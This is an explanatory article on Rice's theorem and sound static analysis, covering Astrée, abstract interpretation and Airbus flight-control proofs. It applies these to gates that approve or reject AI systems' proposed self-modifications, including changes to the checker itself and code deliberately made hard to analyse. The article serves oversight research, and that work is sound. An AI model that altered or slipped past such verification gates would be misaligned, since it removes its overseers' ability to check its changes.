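# What sound static analysis of flight software implies for verifying AI-proposed self-modifications

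## Rice's theorem and what it leaves possible

Static analysis uses programs called static analysers to examine another program's text, without running it, and find out what it can do when it runs. Most analysers look for likely errors, and a few can prove that certain errors never occur. In aviation, such tools have proved that Airbus flight-control programs of more than 100,000 lines contain no run-time errors, which are operations with undefined or forbidden results, such as division by zero. These proofs were possible even though Rice's theorem, a result from 1951, shows that no algorithm can settle such questions for every program. The theorem now comes up in discussions of AI because AI systems have begun to write changes to their own software and models, and someone or something has to check those changes.

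A self-modification is a change that an AI system proposes to its own weights, code, prompts, tools or checking machinery. A gate is the procedure that decides whether to apply it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent proposes an update and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects it. A gate that aims at proof instead returns "approved" when it has proved that the change has the required property, and "don't know" in every other case. "Don't know" therefore covers both harmful changes and harmless ones that the gate could not prove harmless.

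Self-modifications come in four kinds, which differ a good deal in how hard they are to check:

- Changes to the weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine its outputs. A round of further training may alter billions of them while the program that runs the network stays the same.
- Changes to the code, prompts and tools around the network. An agent might patch the script that calls the model, rewrite its own standing instructions or connect itself to a database.
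- Changes to the training procedure, such as new data or a new scoring rule. Their effect appears only later, in the weights that the procedure produces.
- Changes to the checker, meaning the gate itself and the analysers or tests on which it relies. A fault here can spoil every later decision.

Anthropic stated in its stock-market prospectus that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Montoro reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026); the prospectus doesn't define "contribution". Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the source for the research figures. Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development by August, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic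 says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The February share was under 1%. Claude models rated about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records and found no work that Claude did with full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). So people still supervise these changes, but each engineer now has far more code to supervise. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI building its own successors unsupervised. A gate that could prove properties of proposed changes would relieve human reviewers of some of this work.

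### The theorem and its proof

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes, so returning 0 on every input is a semantic property but having fewer than 500 lines is not. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program in a general-purpose language (one that can express every computation) and always answer correctly whether the program has that property.

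The proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program `m` and input `w`, whether `m` eventually halts on `w` or runs for ever. Suppose now that someone had an algorithm D which decided whether a program returns 0 on every input. Take any `m` and `w`, and write this program:

```
def t(y):
    m(w)
    return 0
```

If `m` halts on `w`, `t` returns 0 for every `y`, and if `m` runs forever on `w`, `t` never returns. D's answer for `t` would therefore reveal whether `m` halts on `w`, so D would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, D cannot exist. The proof only requires writing out the text of `t` and giving it to D, without running `t`.

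The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property P, not only for returning zero. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out this general version. If a program that never returns lacks P, we choose a program `q` that has P and change the last line of `t` to `return q(y)`. If `m` halts on `w`, then `t` computes the same function as `q` and so has P. Otherwise `t` never returns and so lacks P. If a program that never returns has P, we instead choose a `q` that lacks it, and `t` has P exactly when `m` does not halt on `w`.

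That last case is the common one in safety work. A program that loops forever satisfies the rule "never return a number above 100", along with most other rules of the form "never do X". So `q` is a program that breaks the rule, and `t` breaks it exactly when `m` halts on `w`.

If a self-modification can be any program, Rice's theorem applies directly. Moser and colleagues hold the present system fixed and ask whether a proposed successor scores higher on some measure of what it computes. Scoring higher is a non-trivial semantic property of the successor, so no gate that always finishes can approve every improvement and reject everything else. They also prove stronger impossibility results about gates. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the theorem to make the same point, but concedes that such limits constrain recursive self-improvement without precluding it.

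### Cases outside the theorem

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for every program. Any one program either has the property or lacks it, and there is often a short proof of which. For example, the program `return 0` returns 0 on every input, and proving this doesn't require solving the halting problem. For some programs, every attempt at proof may fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this of the particular program an engineer is checking.

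The proof also relies on being able to put any `m` inside `t`. It does not apply to a program family (a restricted class of programs) whose rules exclude `t`. For example, Coq, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, accepts only programs that its checker can verify will halt.

However, a restriction on programs can make some properties decidable and leave others undecidable. For example, "returns 0 on every input" is undecidable even for programs that are guaranteed to halt. Given a program `m` and an input `w`, we can write a program that takes a number `y`, simulates `m` on `w` for `y` steps, and returns 1 if `m` has halted by then and 0 if it has not. This program always halts, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when `m` never halts on `w`. A method for deciding the property would therefore also solve the halting problem.

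Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could settle any question about it by going through all its states. This is of little use because even ten 32-bit variables have 2<sup>320</sup> possible combinations of values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tighter bounds help more. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can recover its guarantees by simulating every proposal on a finite list, each for a limited number of steps, but the guarantees then hold only relative to the score as measured within those limits.

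Rice's theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its size. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives this example and that of halting within a given number of steps. The theorem does not cover the second example because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function, so speed is not a property of the function. One can check whether a program halts on a given input within a thousand steps by running it for that many steps.

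Rice's theorem concerns algorithms that must always answer yes or no correctly, so it does not rule out a gate that may answer "don't know".

### Sound and complete gates

A gate or analyser is sound if it never approves something that violates the property it checks, and complete if it approves everything that satisfies that property. A test suite is normally not sound, because a change can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) defines soundness in the same way for gates on changes to a network's parameters. Such a gate tries to construct a proof that the change is safe and accepts the change only if it succeeds. Its rate of false acceptances is therefore zero by construction, whereas a trained classifier could at best learn to make that rate small.

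Analysers of ordinary software usually raise an alarm at each point in the program where they could not rule out an error. The alarm is false if no real execution can produce that error. A sound analyser never misses a real error of the kind it checks for, but it raises false alarms as a result.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that answers "don't know" to every proposal never approves a bad one. Cousot and colleagues call such a verifier vacuously sound. Scrivens excludes it by also requiring the gate to keep accepting improvements. The main difference to measure between two sound gates is therefore how many good proposals each accepts.

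Cousot and colleagues give a version of Rice's theorem for program analysers that limits when a gate can be both sound and complete. In their model, an analyser takes a program and returns an assertion, such as "the output lies between 1 and 5", from a fixed set called an abstract domain. The analyser is sound if the assertion it returns is always true of the program. It is complete if that assertion also implies every other assertion in the set that is true of the program. They prove that when the assertions are semantic, a sound analyser is complete only if every assertion in the set is trivial, meaning true of every program or of none.

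The proof supposes that a sound analyser is also complete, so that an assertion is true of a program exactly when the analyser's output for that program implies it. Because the analyser always finishes and the model requires implication between assertions to be computable, one could then decide the assertion for every program. By Rice's theorem, that is possible only for a trivial assertion. The result also holds for verifiers, which take a program and an assertion and answer "true" or "don't know", much as a gate does. This requires only that the verifier can prove at least one assertion about each program and that, whenever it proves an assertion, it also proves the weaker ones.

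The paper also shows that every sound verifier can be improved, which is more encouraging for people who build these tools. If a sound verifier fails to prove some true assertion about a program Q, a builder can add a special case that answers "true" for exactly that program and that assertion. The new verifier is still sound and proves strictly more than the old one, so there is no best verifier. Somebody must first establish the fact about Q by other means, and a list of special cases would be a poor tool. Still, a builder who knows which programs users will submit can focus on those and let the verifier answer "don't know" for the rest.

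### Restricting the family and over-approximating

One way to live with the theorem is to refuse most programs. Consider a language in which every loop states its number of repetitions in advance and no function can call itself:

```
for i in range(10):
    x = x + 1
```

Every program in this language halts, and a checker can confirm that a program belongs to the language by reading its text. A general-purpose loop such as `while x != 10` halts if `x` starts as a whole number no greater than 10 and runs forever if it starts at 11. The restricted language excludes that loop even when a programmer knows that `x` starts at 0, so its users have to give up or rewrite some good programs.

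The other way is to reason about more behaviours than the program really has. An over-approximation is a set that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. Suppose that a sensor delivers whole numbers from 0 to 10:

```
x = read_sensor()
y = 100 / (x + 1)
```

If `x` lies between 0 and 10, an analyser that records only a range for each value computes that `x + 1` lies between 1 and 11. That range excludes zero, so dividing by `x + 1` is safe. This holds for any sequence of sensor readings, because the analysis covers every possible reading and perhaps some that never occur.

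If the divisor is instead `x*x - x + 1`, the analyser raises a false alarm. The range of `x*x` is 0 to 100, and subtracting a value between 0 and 10 and then adding 1 gives a range of −9 to 101, which includes zero. But for whole numbers from 0 to 10, `x*x` is never smaller than `x`, so the divisor is always at least 1. The analyser misses this because it treats `x*x` and `x` as if they could vary independently.

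Both methods replace the undecidable question with a decidable one, either about the program's text or about a set of behaviours that includes all of the program's own. A favourable answer implies that the program has the desired property, but an unfavourable answer leaves the original question open. The flight-software analysers combine the two methods, because targeting a narrow family of programs makes it feasible to design an over-approximation that raises few false alarms.

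### What one can learn from an AI's source code

Some people also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can learn much about an AI system by reading its code. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* applies it to thought experiments in decision theory, which often let one agent read another's source code and work out how it makes decisions. The post argues that this is undecidable for an arbitrary agent, so an agent cannot do it reliably for another agent's code, or even for its own.

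The argument fails at the step from "no method works for every agent" to "no method works for this agent". People replying to the post made this point, and one added that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that nobody can show any property of any program.

A stronger objection is that an agent's author may have made the code hard to analyse on purpose. This is a serious problem for a reader who must reach a verdict on every agent, but a gate can require each proposal to belong to a family it can analyse or to come with a proof it can check, and return "don't know" for everything else. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar position. It uses Rice's theorem to argue that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, then points out that provably aligned systems can still be built from a finite set of operations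 already proven to be aligned. It concludes that the guarantee should come from the architecture and not from a check added afterwards. Finding such operations remains hard, as does defining "aligned" precisely enough to prove that they are.

Undecidability may not be the main obstacle to verifying a neural network. One pass through a network of fixed size is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, with no loop that could run forever. The code for that pass can be short, and an analyst might well prove it free of run-time errors. But the analyst would have learned almost nothing about the billions of weights that the code reads from a file, and the network's answers depend on those weights.

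## The restrictions that made flight software checkable

Astrée, the analyser behind the Airbus proofs, looks for run-time errors in programs written in C, a language that gives programmers direct control of memory and does little to stop them from misusing it. A team in Paris began work on Astrée in November 2001, according to the project's page, École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The team built it for only one family of C programs, the control software that reads sensors and sends commands to machinery at every tick of a clock. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007), first presented in June 2003, describes the family and the first large results.

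### The program family

Every program in the family has the same outline:

```
set the state variables to their starting values
loop forever:
    read the sensor inputs
    compute the outputs and the new state
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

Control engineers draw the calculation as a block diagram, in which boxes such as adders, switches and delays pass signals to one another. A tool then turns the diagram into C, and people write only some parts by hand. Generated code repeats the same patterns many times, so it lacks much of the variety that makes ordinary software hard to analyse. When Blanchet and colleagues found the cause of one false alarm and changed the analyser to deal with it, dozens or even hundreds of others usually disappeared too. But some generated patterns are harder to analyse than what a person would write. Instead of one combined condition,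 the tool might store the result of a test in a variable and use it only after other steps, so the analyser has to keep track of how the variable relates to the test.

The single outer loop makes it possible to analyse a flight program even though its execution has no natural end. Every pass starts at the same line, so the analyser only needs to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass.

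Fixed scheduling prevents a different kind of explosion, in the number of possible execution orders. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that, for its most critical real-time software, Airbus decides the order in which tasks share the processor when it designs the program. If two tasks of ten steps each could interrupt one another at any step, they could interleave in 184,756 ways, whereas a fixed order allows only one.

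Programs in the family also contain no recursion, meaning no function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Recursive calls can nest to a depth that depends on the data. Without them, Astrée can treat each call as if the programmer had copied the function's code there, and so keep separate facts for each call.

The ban on dynamic memory allocation means that a program cannot allocate more memory while it runs, so the number of variables does not grow during a flight and the analyser can list them all in advance. The main program in the 2003 study had about 10,000 variables that last for the whole run, or more than 21,000 counting array elements separately.

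A pointer is a variable that holds the address of another variable. If an analyser can't determine where a pointer points, a write through it might change any of several variables, so the analyser's information about all of them becomes less precise. Programs in the family use pointers only to pass variables to functions. Astrée analyses each call separately, so it can usually determine which variable the caller passed.

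The limit on mission time removes false alarms about counters. Consider this line inside the main loop:

```
if (event) n = n + 1;
```

If the loop could run forever, `n` might eventually exceed the largest number its variable can hold. But `n` increases by at most one per tick. If a tick lasts 10 milliseconds and no flight exceeds 24 hours, `n` cannot pass 8,640,000, while a 32-bit variable can hold numbers above two billion. Astrée's users therefore supply a maximum operating time, and the analyser compares counters with a hidden clock. Before the designers added this clock, counters caused many of the false alarms.

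Finally, users declare ranges for the sensor inputs. The code doesn't specify what values a sensor will deliver, so without a declared range an analyser must allow every value that fits in the variable. In the earlier example, `100 / (x + 1)`, it would then raise an alarm because `x` might be −1. For the flight programs, users only had to give ranges for a few hardware registers. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes how Airbus had automated this step by 2018 with tools that generate the list of inputs and their ranges from the software's design files.

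Each declared range is an assumption about the environment, and the proof holds only while the hardware delivers values within that range. If a faulty sensor delivers −1 to a program that Astrée has proved safe for readings from 0 to 10, the division fails despite the proof.

Some of these restrictions are necessary for soundness and others only for precision. The original Astrée followed a single order of execution, so it could miss errors in a program whose tasks interrupt one another. Miné and Delmas (2015) say in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* that it is not sound for such programs. By contrast, leaving out a sensor's range or the maximum flight time produces more false alarms but no wrong approvals. Before the analysis begins, Astrée enforces some of the restrictions itself by rejecting programs that contain constructs it does not support.

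### From 1,200 false alarms to none

Blanchet and colleagues started from an earlier analyser that had given encouraging results on programs of a few thousand lines. To improve it, they chose a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They took sample alarms and worked backwards through the code to find the fact the analyser had missed. If an existing abstract domain could express that fact, they made the calculation more exact. Otherwise they designed a new domain.

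The study's main program had 132,000 lines of C, or 75,000 after preliminary simplification. The earlier analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it, while the improved one raised 11, and 3 on some versions of the program. École Normale Supérieure reports that by November 2003 Astrée could automatically prove that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and used 300 megabytes of memory.

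A tool refined in this way might have worked only on the code its designers had studied. The Airbus A380 was a harder test because its flight-control programs were still in development. The team began extending Astrée for these programs in January 2004, and Airbus began using it operationally at the end of that year, a few months before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. By 2015, Airbus was using Astrée on control programs of up to 650,000 lines. The Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris say in *Astrée* that the tool's precision depends on two rounds of specialisation, in which designers build the analyser for a family of programs and the user then tunes it to each program.

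Removing the last few alarms mattered because even a low rate leaves too many to examine. According to École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even at 1%, a program with 100,000 operations would produce 1,000 false alarms. The engineer who receives them does not know that they are false, so someone has to show, for each one, that the error cannot happen. Until then, there is no proof that the program is free of errors. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that examining the alarms from a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. Souyris and Delmas also insist that users must reduce the remaining false alarms to zero.

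The same 5% would do little harm in a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler can use static analysis to find and delete unnecessary safety checks, such as a test that an array index is within bounds. If the analysis is inconclusive, the compiler leaves the check in and the program runs slightly slower. A verifier has a similarly harmless fallback only if someone is willing to add a check to the program or give up the change.

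### Code outside the family

Much aircraft software does not fit the A340 pattern. Cockpit displays and maintenance systems often consist of several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor and share memory. A high-priority thread can interrupt a lower-priority one at almost any point. A sound analysis must cover every resulting order of execution, but Miné points out in *AstréeA* that listing them all is impractical.

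AstréeA extends Astrée to multithreaded programs. It analyses each thread separately and records the values the thread may write to shared variables. It then analyses every thread again, allowing those values to appear whenever another thread could have written them, and repeats this until it finds no new values. The method is sound, but it initially ignored most of the timing and locking rules that keep threads from interfering with one another.

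Airbus supplied an example program of about 1.6 million lines. *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a project summary from the French research agency ANR, says that after four years the first AstréeA prototype could analyse the whole program, "albeit with many alarms". Miné and Delmas put the early count at more than 12,000 alarms. By 2015 the researchers had reduced it to 1,095, on a program they list as 2.1 million lines after preprocessing. The analysis took 24 hours.

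At that point 99.94% of the lines had no alarm. The hand-written code made up about 5% of the program but produced most of the alarms and needed nearly all of the 2,302 hints that the researchers inserted to guide the analyser. This fits the experience with the A340, where uniform generated code had made it worthwhile to eliminate one cause of false alarms at a time.

Airbus engineers then tried AstréeA on a similar application for another aircraft. It shared about a fifth of its hand-written code with the first application, and the engineers reused much of their earlier work. AstréeA still raised 8,573 alarms on one version of the program and 10,735 on another, and the analysis was about six times slower than for the first application. Miné and Delmas attribute the gap to the greater effort put into fitting the analyser to the first program. Because the second program was less critical,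 they aimed for one alarm per 500 hand-written lines and one per 10,000 generated lines, rather than zero.

Analyzing programs outside the family also required much larger assumptions about the environment. The A340 software runs directly on its computer, so a few input ranges and a time limit can describe its environment. The threaded programs call an operating system, so the researchers had to write a 3,900-line model of 66 system calls. If that model omits something the real operating system can do, the analysis may miss an error.

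The commercial version of Astrée has since incorporated these extensions. Miné, Mauborgne and colleagues (2016), in *Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level*, report that it supports dynamic memory allocation and threads, though it still raises an alarm at a recursive call and does not analyse the call further. They also ran it on car software. In one program of 358,335 lines, it raised alarms at 1,796 places for ordinary run-time errors and at nearly 16,000 places for data races, in which two threads use the same variable without protection and at least one of them changes it. The program mostly protected its shared data by switching interrupts off and on again, which Astrée did not yet model precisely. Another car program, of about 1.7 million lines, came with parts missing and an incomplete description of its environment, and the analysis reached only 46% of its code.

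### What aviation authorities accept

Software for civil aircraft needs approval from certification authorities, who apply a standard called DO-178. Its revision B, from 1992, relied on reviews, analyses and tests. It mentioned formal methods, which are mathematical ways of specifying and checking software, but gave no guidance on them. A company that wanted to replace a required test with a proof therefore had to persuade the authorities itself. Airbus did this for "unit proof", in which a tool proves that a single C function satisfies a written description of its inputs and outputs. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, say unit proof has replaced some testing for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

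Revision C, issued in late 2011, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which allows proofs to count towards many of the standard's objectives, including some that previously required tests, such as showing that a program has no arithmetic overflow and never reads outside an array. Miné and Delmas explain that the key requirement is soundness, which the applicant must justify. Many commercial bug-finding tools don't meet it because they make simplifying assumptions and can miss errors.

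The applicant has several other things to show:

- The assumptions behind the proof, such as the range of values from a sensor, must be known, understood and justified.
- A result about the C code must also hold for the machine code that the aircraft runs. Airbus has been adopting CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning.
- The analyser itself must pass a qualification process. Under revision B, Souyris and colleagues explain, this meant running it on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected results.
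- The requirements must cover every input condition and every output, and reviewers must look for code that serves no requirement. A proof that a program meets its requirements would not reveal a missing requirement.

Tests on the real hardware are still required, partly because they also find faults in the hardware. So under DO-333, a proof counts as evidence for particular objectives, and the rest of the certification process still applies.

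Airbus uses the same approach for several other properties. The effect of over-approximation depends on the tool. In Astrée it causes false alarms, while in a tool that calculates running time it makes the estimate too high, so engineers may have to reserve more processor time than the program needs. The table shows the position Brahmi and colleagues described in 2018. "Certification credit" means that the authorities accept the result as evidence for one of the standard's objectives.

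| Property | Tool | What the tool establishes | Use at Airbus in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution time | aiT | An upper bound on how long a task can take | Certification credit |
| Stack use | StackAnalyzer | An upper bound on the working memory that a task's function calls need | Certification credit |
| Data flow | Fan-C | Whether data moves between parts of the program as the design specifies | Certification credit |
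| Run-time errors | Astrée | Absence of errors such as overflow and division by zero | Used before certification |
| Rounding error | Fluctuat | Bounds on the gap between computed results and exact arithmetic | Moving from research to development teams |

Airbus was therefore not yet getting certification credit for using Astrée, the best known of these tools, although it had announced in 2015 that it planned to seek it. The standard had allowed this credit for several years, but a company still has to qualify the tool and fit it into its own procedures.

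The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. Slides by Kästner (2025), in *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications*, show that its products still include Astrée, aiT, StackAnalyzer and CompCert, and that Astrée now checks for deadlocks (threads that wait for one another forever) as well as data races. Outside aviation, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen uses Astrée in certifying the control software of emergency generators for power plants, according to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*.

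### What carries over to self-modifications

Flight-control software was suitable for proof before Astrée existed. Its makers had chosen simple, predictable designs to make verification easier, and their coding rules already excluded features such as dynamic memory allocation. Astrée's designers fitted the analyser to the existing code. They could not ask for changes, even to a library function, and had no access to the diagrams from which a code generator had produced the code.

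The designer of a gate for self-modifications can require the AI system to rewrite any proposal that falls outside the program family. Airbus similarly uses a tool to check its programmers' C code against coding rules, and Brahmi and colleagues say that the resulting restrictions make the later analyses and proofs more automatic. An AI system may be able to rewrite a rejected proposal with little effort, so a gate could impose a narrower family than human programmers would accept.

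Fitting the analyser to a family of programs is harder to speed up by imposing rules. Specialists needed two years to reach zero alarms for one family and one class of errors, and code without those errors can still do the wrong thing. AstréeA's results also suggest that the family has to stay fairly stable, since a second program with a similar purpose and structure left about eight times as many alarms as the first. If an agent kept adopting new libraries and new kinds of data, the gate would therefore return "don't know" for most of its changes until someone extended the analyser to cover them.

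## How over-approximation proves the absence of errors

Astrée's proofs use abstract interpretation, a method Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The analyser works through the program's text roughly as a computer would, but it keeps a description of all the values each variable might have instead of a single value.

### From instructions to ranges

The designer first chooses an abstract domain, the kind of facts that the analyser can record. The simplest one used in Astrée is the interval domain, which keeps a range for each variable, as in the earlier sensor example. Every instruction then needs a counterpart that works on ranges. Consider a program with two branches:

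```
x = read_sensor()      # a whole number from 0 to 10
if x > 4:
    y = x - 4
else:
    y = 1
z = 100 / y
```

The analyser follows both branches. In the first, `x` must lie in [5, 10], so `y` lies in [1, 6]. In the second, `y` is exactly 1. Where the branches meet, the analyser joins the two results into the smallest range that contains both, which is [1, 6]. That range excludes zero, so the division is safe.

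Joining can lose information. If one branch left `y` in [−5, −1] and the other in [1, 5], the join would be [−5, 5], which includes 0 because an interval cannot have a hole in it. The analyser would then raise a false alarm at the division. Blanchet and colleagues' analyser avoids this in a few functions that the user selects, by postponing the join and analysing the rest of the function separately for each branch. Doing so everywhere would take too long.

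The proof depends on a soundness condition for each instruction. Let F be what the instruction really does to a set of program states, and let F♯ be the analyser's version of it. Let γ(a) be the set of all states that fit a description a. The analyser's version is sound if, for every description a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

The analysis of an instruction is sound if running the instruction on any state that fits the old description gives a result that fits the new one. For `x - 4` with `x` in [5, 10], the real results are the whole numbers from 1 to 6. The answer [1, 6] is sound, and so is the less precise [0, 50], but [2, 6] is unsound because it leaves out 1. If the analysis of every instruction is sound, so is the analysis of any sequence of instructions, because each step starts from a description that covers every real state. Designers can therefore prove an analyser sound one instruction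 at a time, before seeing any of the programs it will check.

### Finding an invariant for a loop

Loops take more work, because the analyser has to find an invariant for each one. École Normale Supérieure gives an example that contains this loop:

```
x = 5
loop forever:
    x = 0.9 * x + 35
```

The real values are 5, 39.5, 70.55 and so on, rising towards 350 without passing it. The analyser isn't given this limit. It starts with the range [5, 5], applies the loop body and joins the result with the range it already had. Repeating this gives [5, 39.5], then [5, 70.55], then [5, 98.495]. After n passes the upper bound is 350 − 345 × 0.9<sup>n</sup>, so in exact arithmetic it would grow with every pass. None of these ranges is an invariant, because one more pass always produces a value outside it.

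Widening avoids this endless climb by guessing. When a bound keeps growing, the analyser raises it to the next number on a list of thresholds and tests whether the new range holds. Suppose the list contains 100 and 500. The loop body turns 100 into 0.9 × 100 + 35 = 125, which lies outside [5, 100], so that guess fails. It turns 500 into 485 and the lower bound of 5 into 39.5, which both lie inside [5, 500]. Since `x` starts in this range and any pass that starts in the range ends in it, [5, 500] is an invariant. A bad guess slows the analysis but cannot make it unsound, because the analyser tests every guess.

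Narrowing then recovers some of the lost precision. Applying the loop body to [5, 500] and joining the result with the starting value gives [5, 485]. Repeating this lowers the upper bound to 471.5, then 459.35, and to about 402 after ten rounds, approaching 350. Each of these ranges is also an invariant, so the analyser can stop after any round.

Finally, the analyser goes through the loop body once more, starting from the invariant, and checks every dangerous operation. Only this pass raises alarms, because the ranges in earlier passes were provisional. Here it checks whether `0.9 * x + 35` could overflow. The expression cannot overflow, because the invariant keeps its result below about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, the largest number a 32-bit floating-point variable can hold.

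The thresholds do not need to be well chosen. For a loop of the form `x = α*x + β`, with α at least 0 and less than 1 and β positive, any threshold works if it is at least as large as both the starting value and β/(1 − α), which here is 35/0.1 = 350. Blanchet and colleagues used a list in which each threshold is a fixed multiple of the one before. At first the multiple hardly mattered, but once they had removed most other causes of imprecision, they needed more closely spaced thresholds to eliminate some false alarms.

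The most basic form of widening has no thresholds and moves any growing bound straight to infinity. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues show in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that this can be enough when followed by narrowing. In their example, `x` starts at 1 and increases by 2 while it is below 100. Widening sends the upper bound to infinity, and narrowing uses the loop's test to bring it back to 99. Narrowing would not help with the loop `x = 0.9 * x + 35`, which has no such test, because 0.9 times infinity plus 35 is still infinity.

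The standard way to analyze loops is still widening followed by narrowing. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) expresses both phases as rules of a proof system, so analyzing a loop becomes a formal derivation.

### A filter that intervals cannot bound

In École Normale Supérieure's example, `x` then feeds a digital filter, a small calculation that smooths a stream of readings. Flight-control software contains many of these. With the variables renamed, the filter computes its output `p` as follows:

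```
p = 0.5*x - 0.7*x1 + 0.4*x2 + 1.5*p1 - 0.7*p2
```

Here `x1` and `x2` are the previous two inputs, and `p1` and `p2` are the previous two outputs. When the input settles at 350, the output does too.

Intervals cannot show that the output stays bounded. If `p1` and `p2` both lie between −M and M, then `1.5*p1` can reach 1.5M and `-0.7*p2` can reach 0.7M, so the next output could reach 2.2M even without any input. Every finite threshold therefore fails, the range becomes infinite, and the analyser raises an overflow alarm. Engineers cannot simply dismiss such alarms, because an overflow while converting a number to an integer led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

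The output reaches 2.2M only if it was at M one tick ago and at −M the tick before. The filter cannot keep making such swings, but a separate interval for each variable doesn't record how consecutive outputs are related. Blanchet and colleagues used a fact about both outputs at once. For this filter, it concerns the quantity

Q = p1² − 1.5·p1·p2 + 0.7·p2².

The pairs (p1, p2) for which Q is no larger than some number k form a filled ellipse. Leave out the inputs for a moment, so that the next output is p = 1.5·p1 − 0.7·p2 and the pair (p1, p2) becomes (p, p1). Substituting the new pair into the formula gives

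p² − 1.5·p·p1 + 0.7·p1² = 0.7·Q.

Each tick therefore multiplies Q by 0.7, and the outputs move to a smaller ellipse of the same shape. If the inputs change the output by at most t, they add at most t to √Q. Since √0.7 is about 0.837, the new √Q is at most 0.837 times the old one, plus t. This has the same form as `x = 0.9 * x + 35`, so √Q has a stable bound of about 6.1t.

If `x`, `x1` and `x2` each lie between 0 and 350, their combined contribution lies between −245 and 315, so t is 315. In exact arithmetic, √Q then stays below about 1,930, which keeps the output between roughly −4,350 and 4,350. This bound is loose because the calculation treats the three inputs as independent. A steady input of 350, for example, contributes only 175 − 245 + 140 = 70. Feret's *Static Analysis of Digital Filters* describes a more accurate domain, which tracks the most recent inputs individually so that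 their effects can cancel. Astrée's own bound for this filter is ±1,327.05, with rounding errors included. That is nearly four times the value at which the output settles, but any bound far below the overflow limit is enough to rule out overflow.

*The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues) gives a geometric explanation. Each tick rotates the set of possible output pairs and shrinks it slightly. When a square or an octagon rotates, some corner always sticks out of the original shape, but an ellipse with the right proportions stays inside its original outline.

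### Other false alarms and the domains that remove them

Many false alarms arise because the analyser has forgotten a connection between variables. This loop counts events and sometimes resets the count:

```
n = 0
for i in range(1000):
    if event(): n = n + 1
    if reset(): n = 0
```

With intervals alone, the upper bound of `n` goes to infinity, and no test on `n` lowers it. The octagon domain also records limits on the sum or difference of two variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Miné explains in *The Octagon Abstract Domain* that the name comes from the region these limits enclose for two variables, which has at most eight sides. In this loop, the domain shows that `n` is never greater than `i`, so it never exceeds 1,000.

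The same domain handles a rate limiter, which makes an output follow an input without changing too quickly. In an example from Cousot and colleagues, the input lies between −128 and 128, and the output can change by at most 16 per tick. The output never leaves the input's range, but an analysis using intervals allows for it to climb by another 16 at every tick. With octagons, Astrée can prove that any bound of 144 or more is stable. Using its thresholds, it finds a bound of 261, which is loose but rules out overflow.

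The time needed to analyze octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée applies them to small groups of variables that appear together in the code. For the A340-sized program in Blanchet and colleagues' study, it formed 2,600 groups of about four variables each, and only 400 of these improved the result. The researchers could run the full analysis overnight and use only the helpful groups the next day. This was safe even after the program had changed, because leaving out a group can cause a false alarm but cannot hide an error.

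Decision trees help when a program stores the result of a test and uses it later, as generated flight code often does:

```
b = (x == 0)
...
if not b:
    y = 1 / x
```

This division is safe, but an analyser that keeps separate ranges for `b` and `x` does not record how the two are related. A decision tree does, by keeping one description of `x` for when `b` is true and another for when it is false. Each further true-or-false variable doubles the number of cases. In early trials some groups contained 36 such variables, which allows almost 69 billion combinations, so the designers limited each group to three.

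Simple algebra removes other false alarms. If `x` lies in [0, 1], calculating `x - 0.2*x` one step at a time gives the range [−0.2, 1], which wrongly includes negative numbers. Astrée first simplifies the expression to `0.8*x` and gets [0, 0.8]. This would not help with the earlier divisor `x*x - x + 1`, because squaring `x` is not linear and the resulting range would still contain zero.

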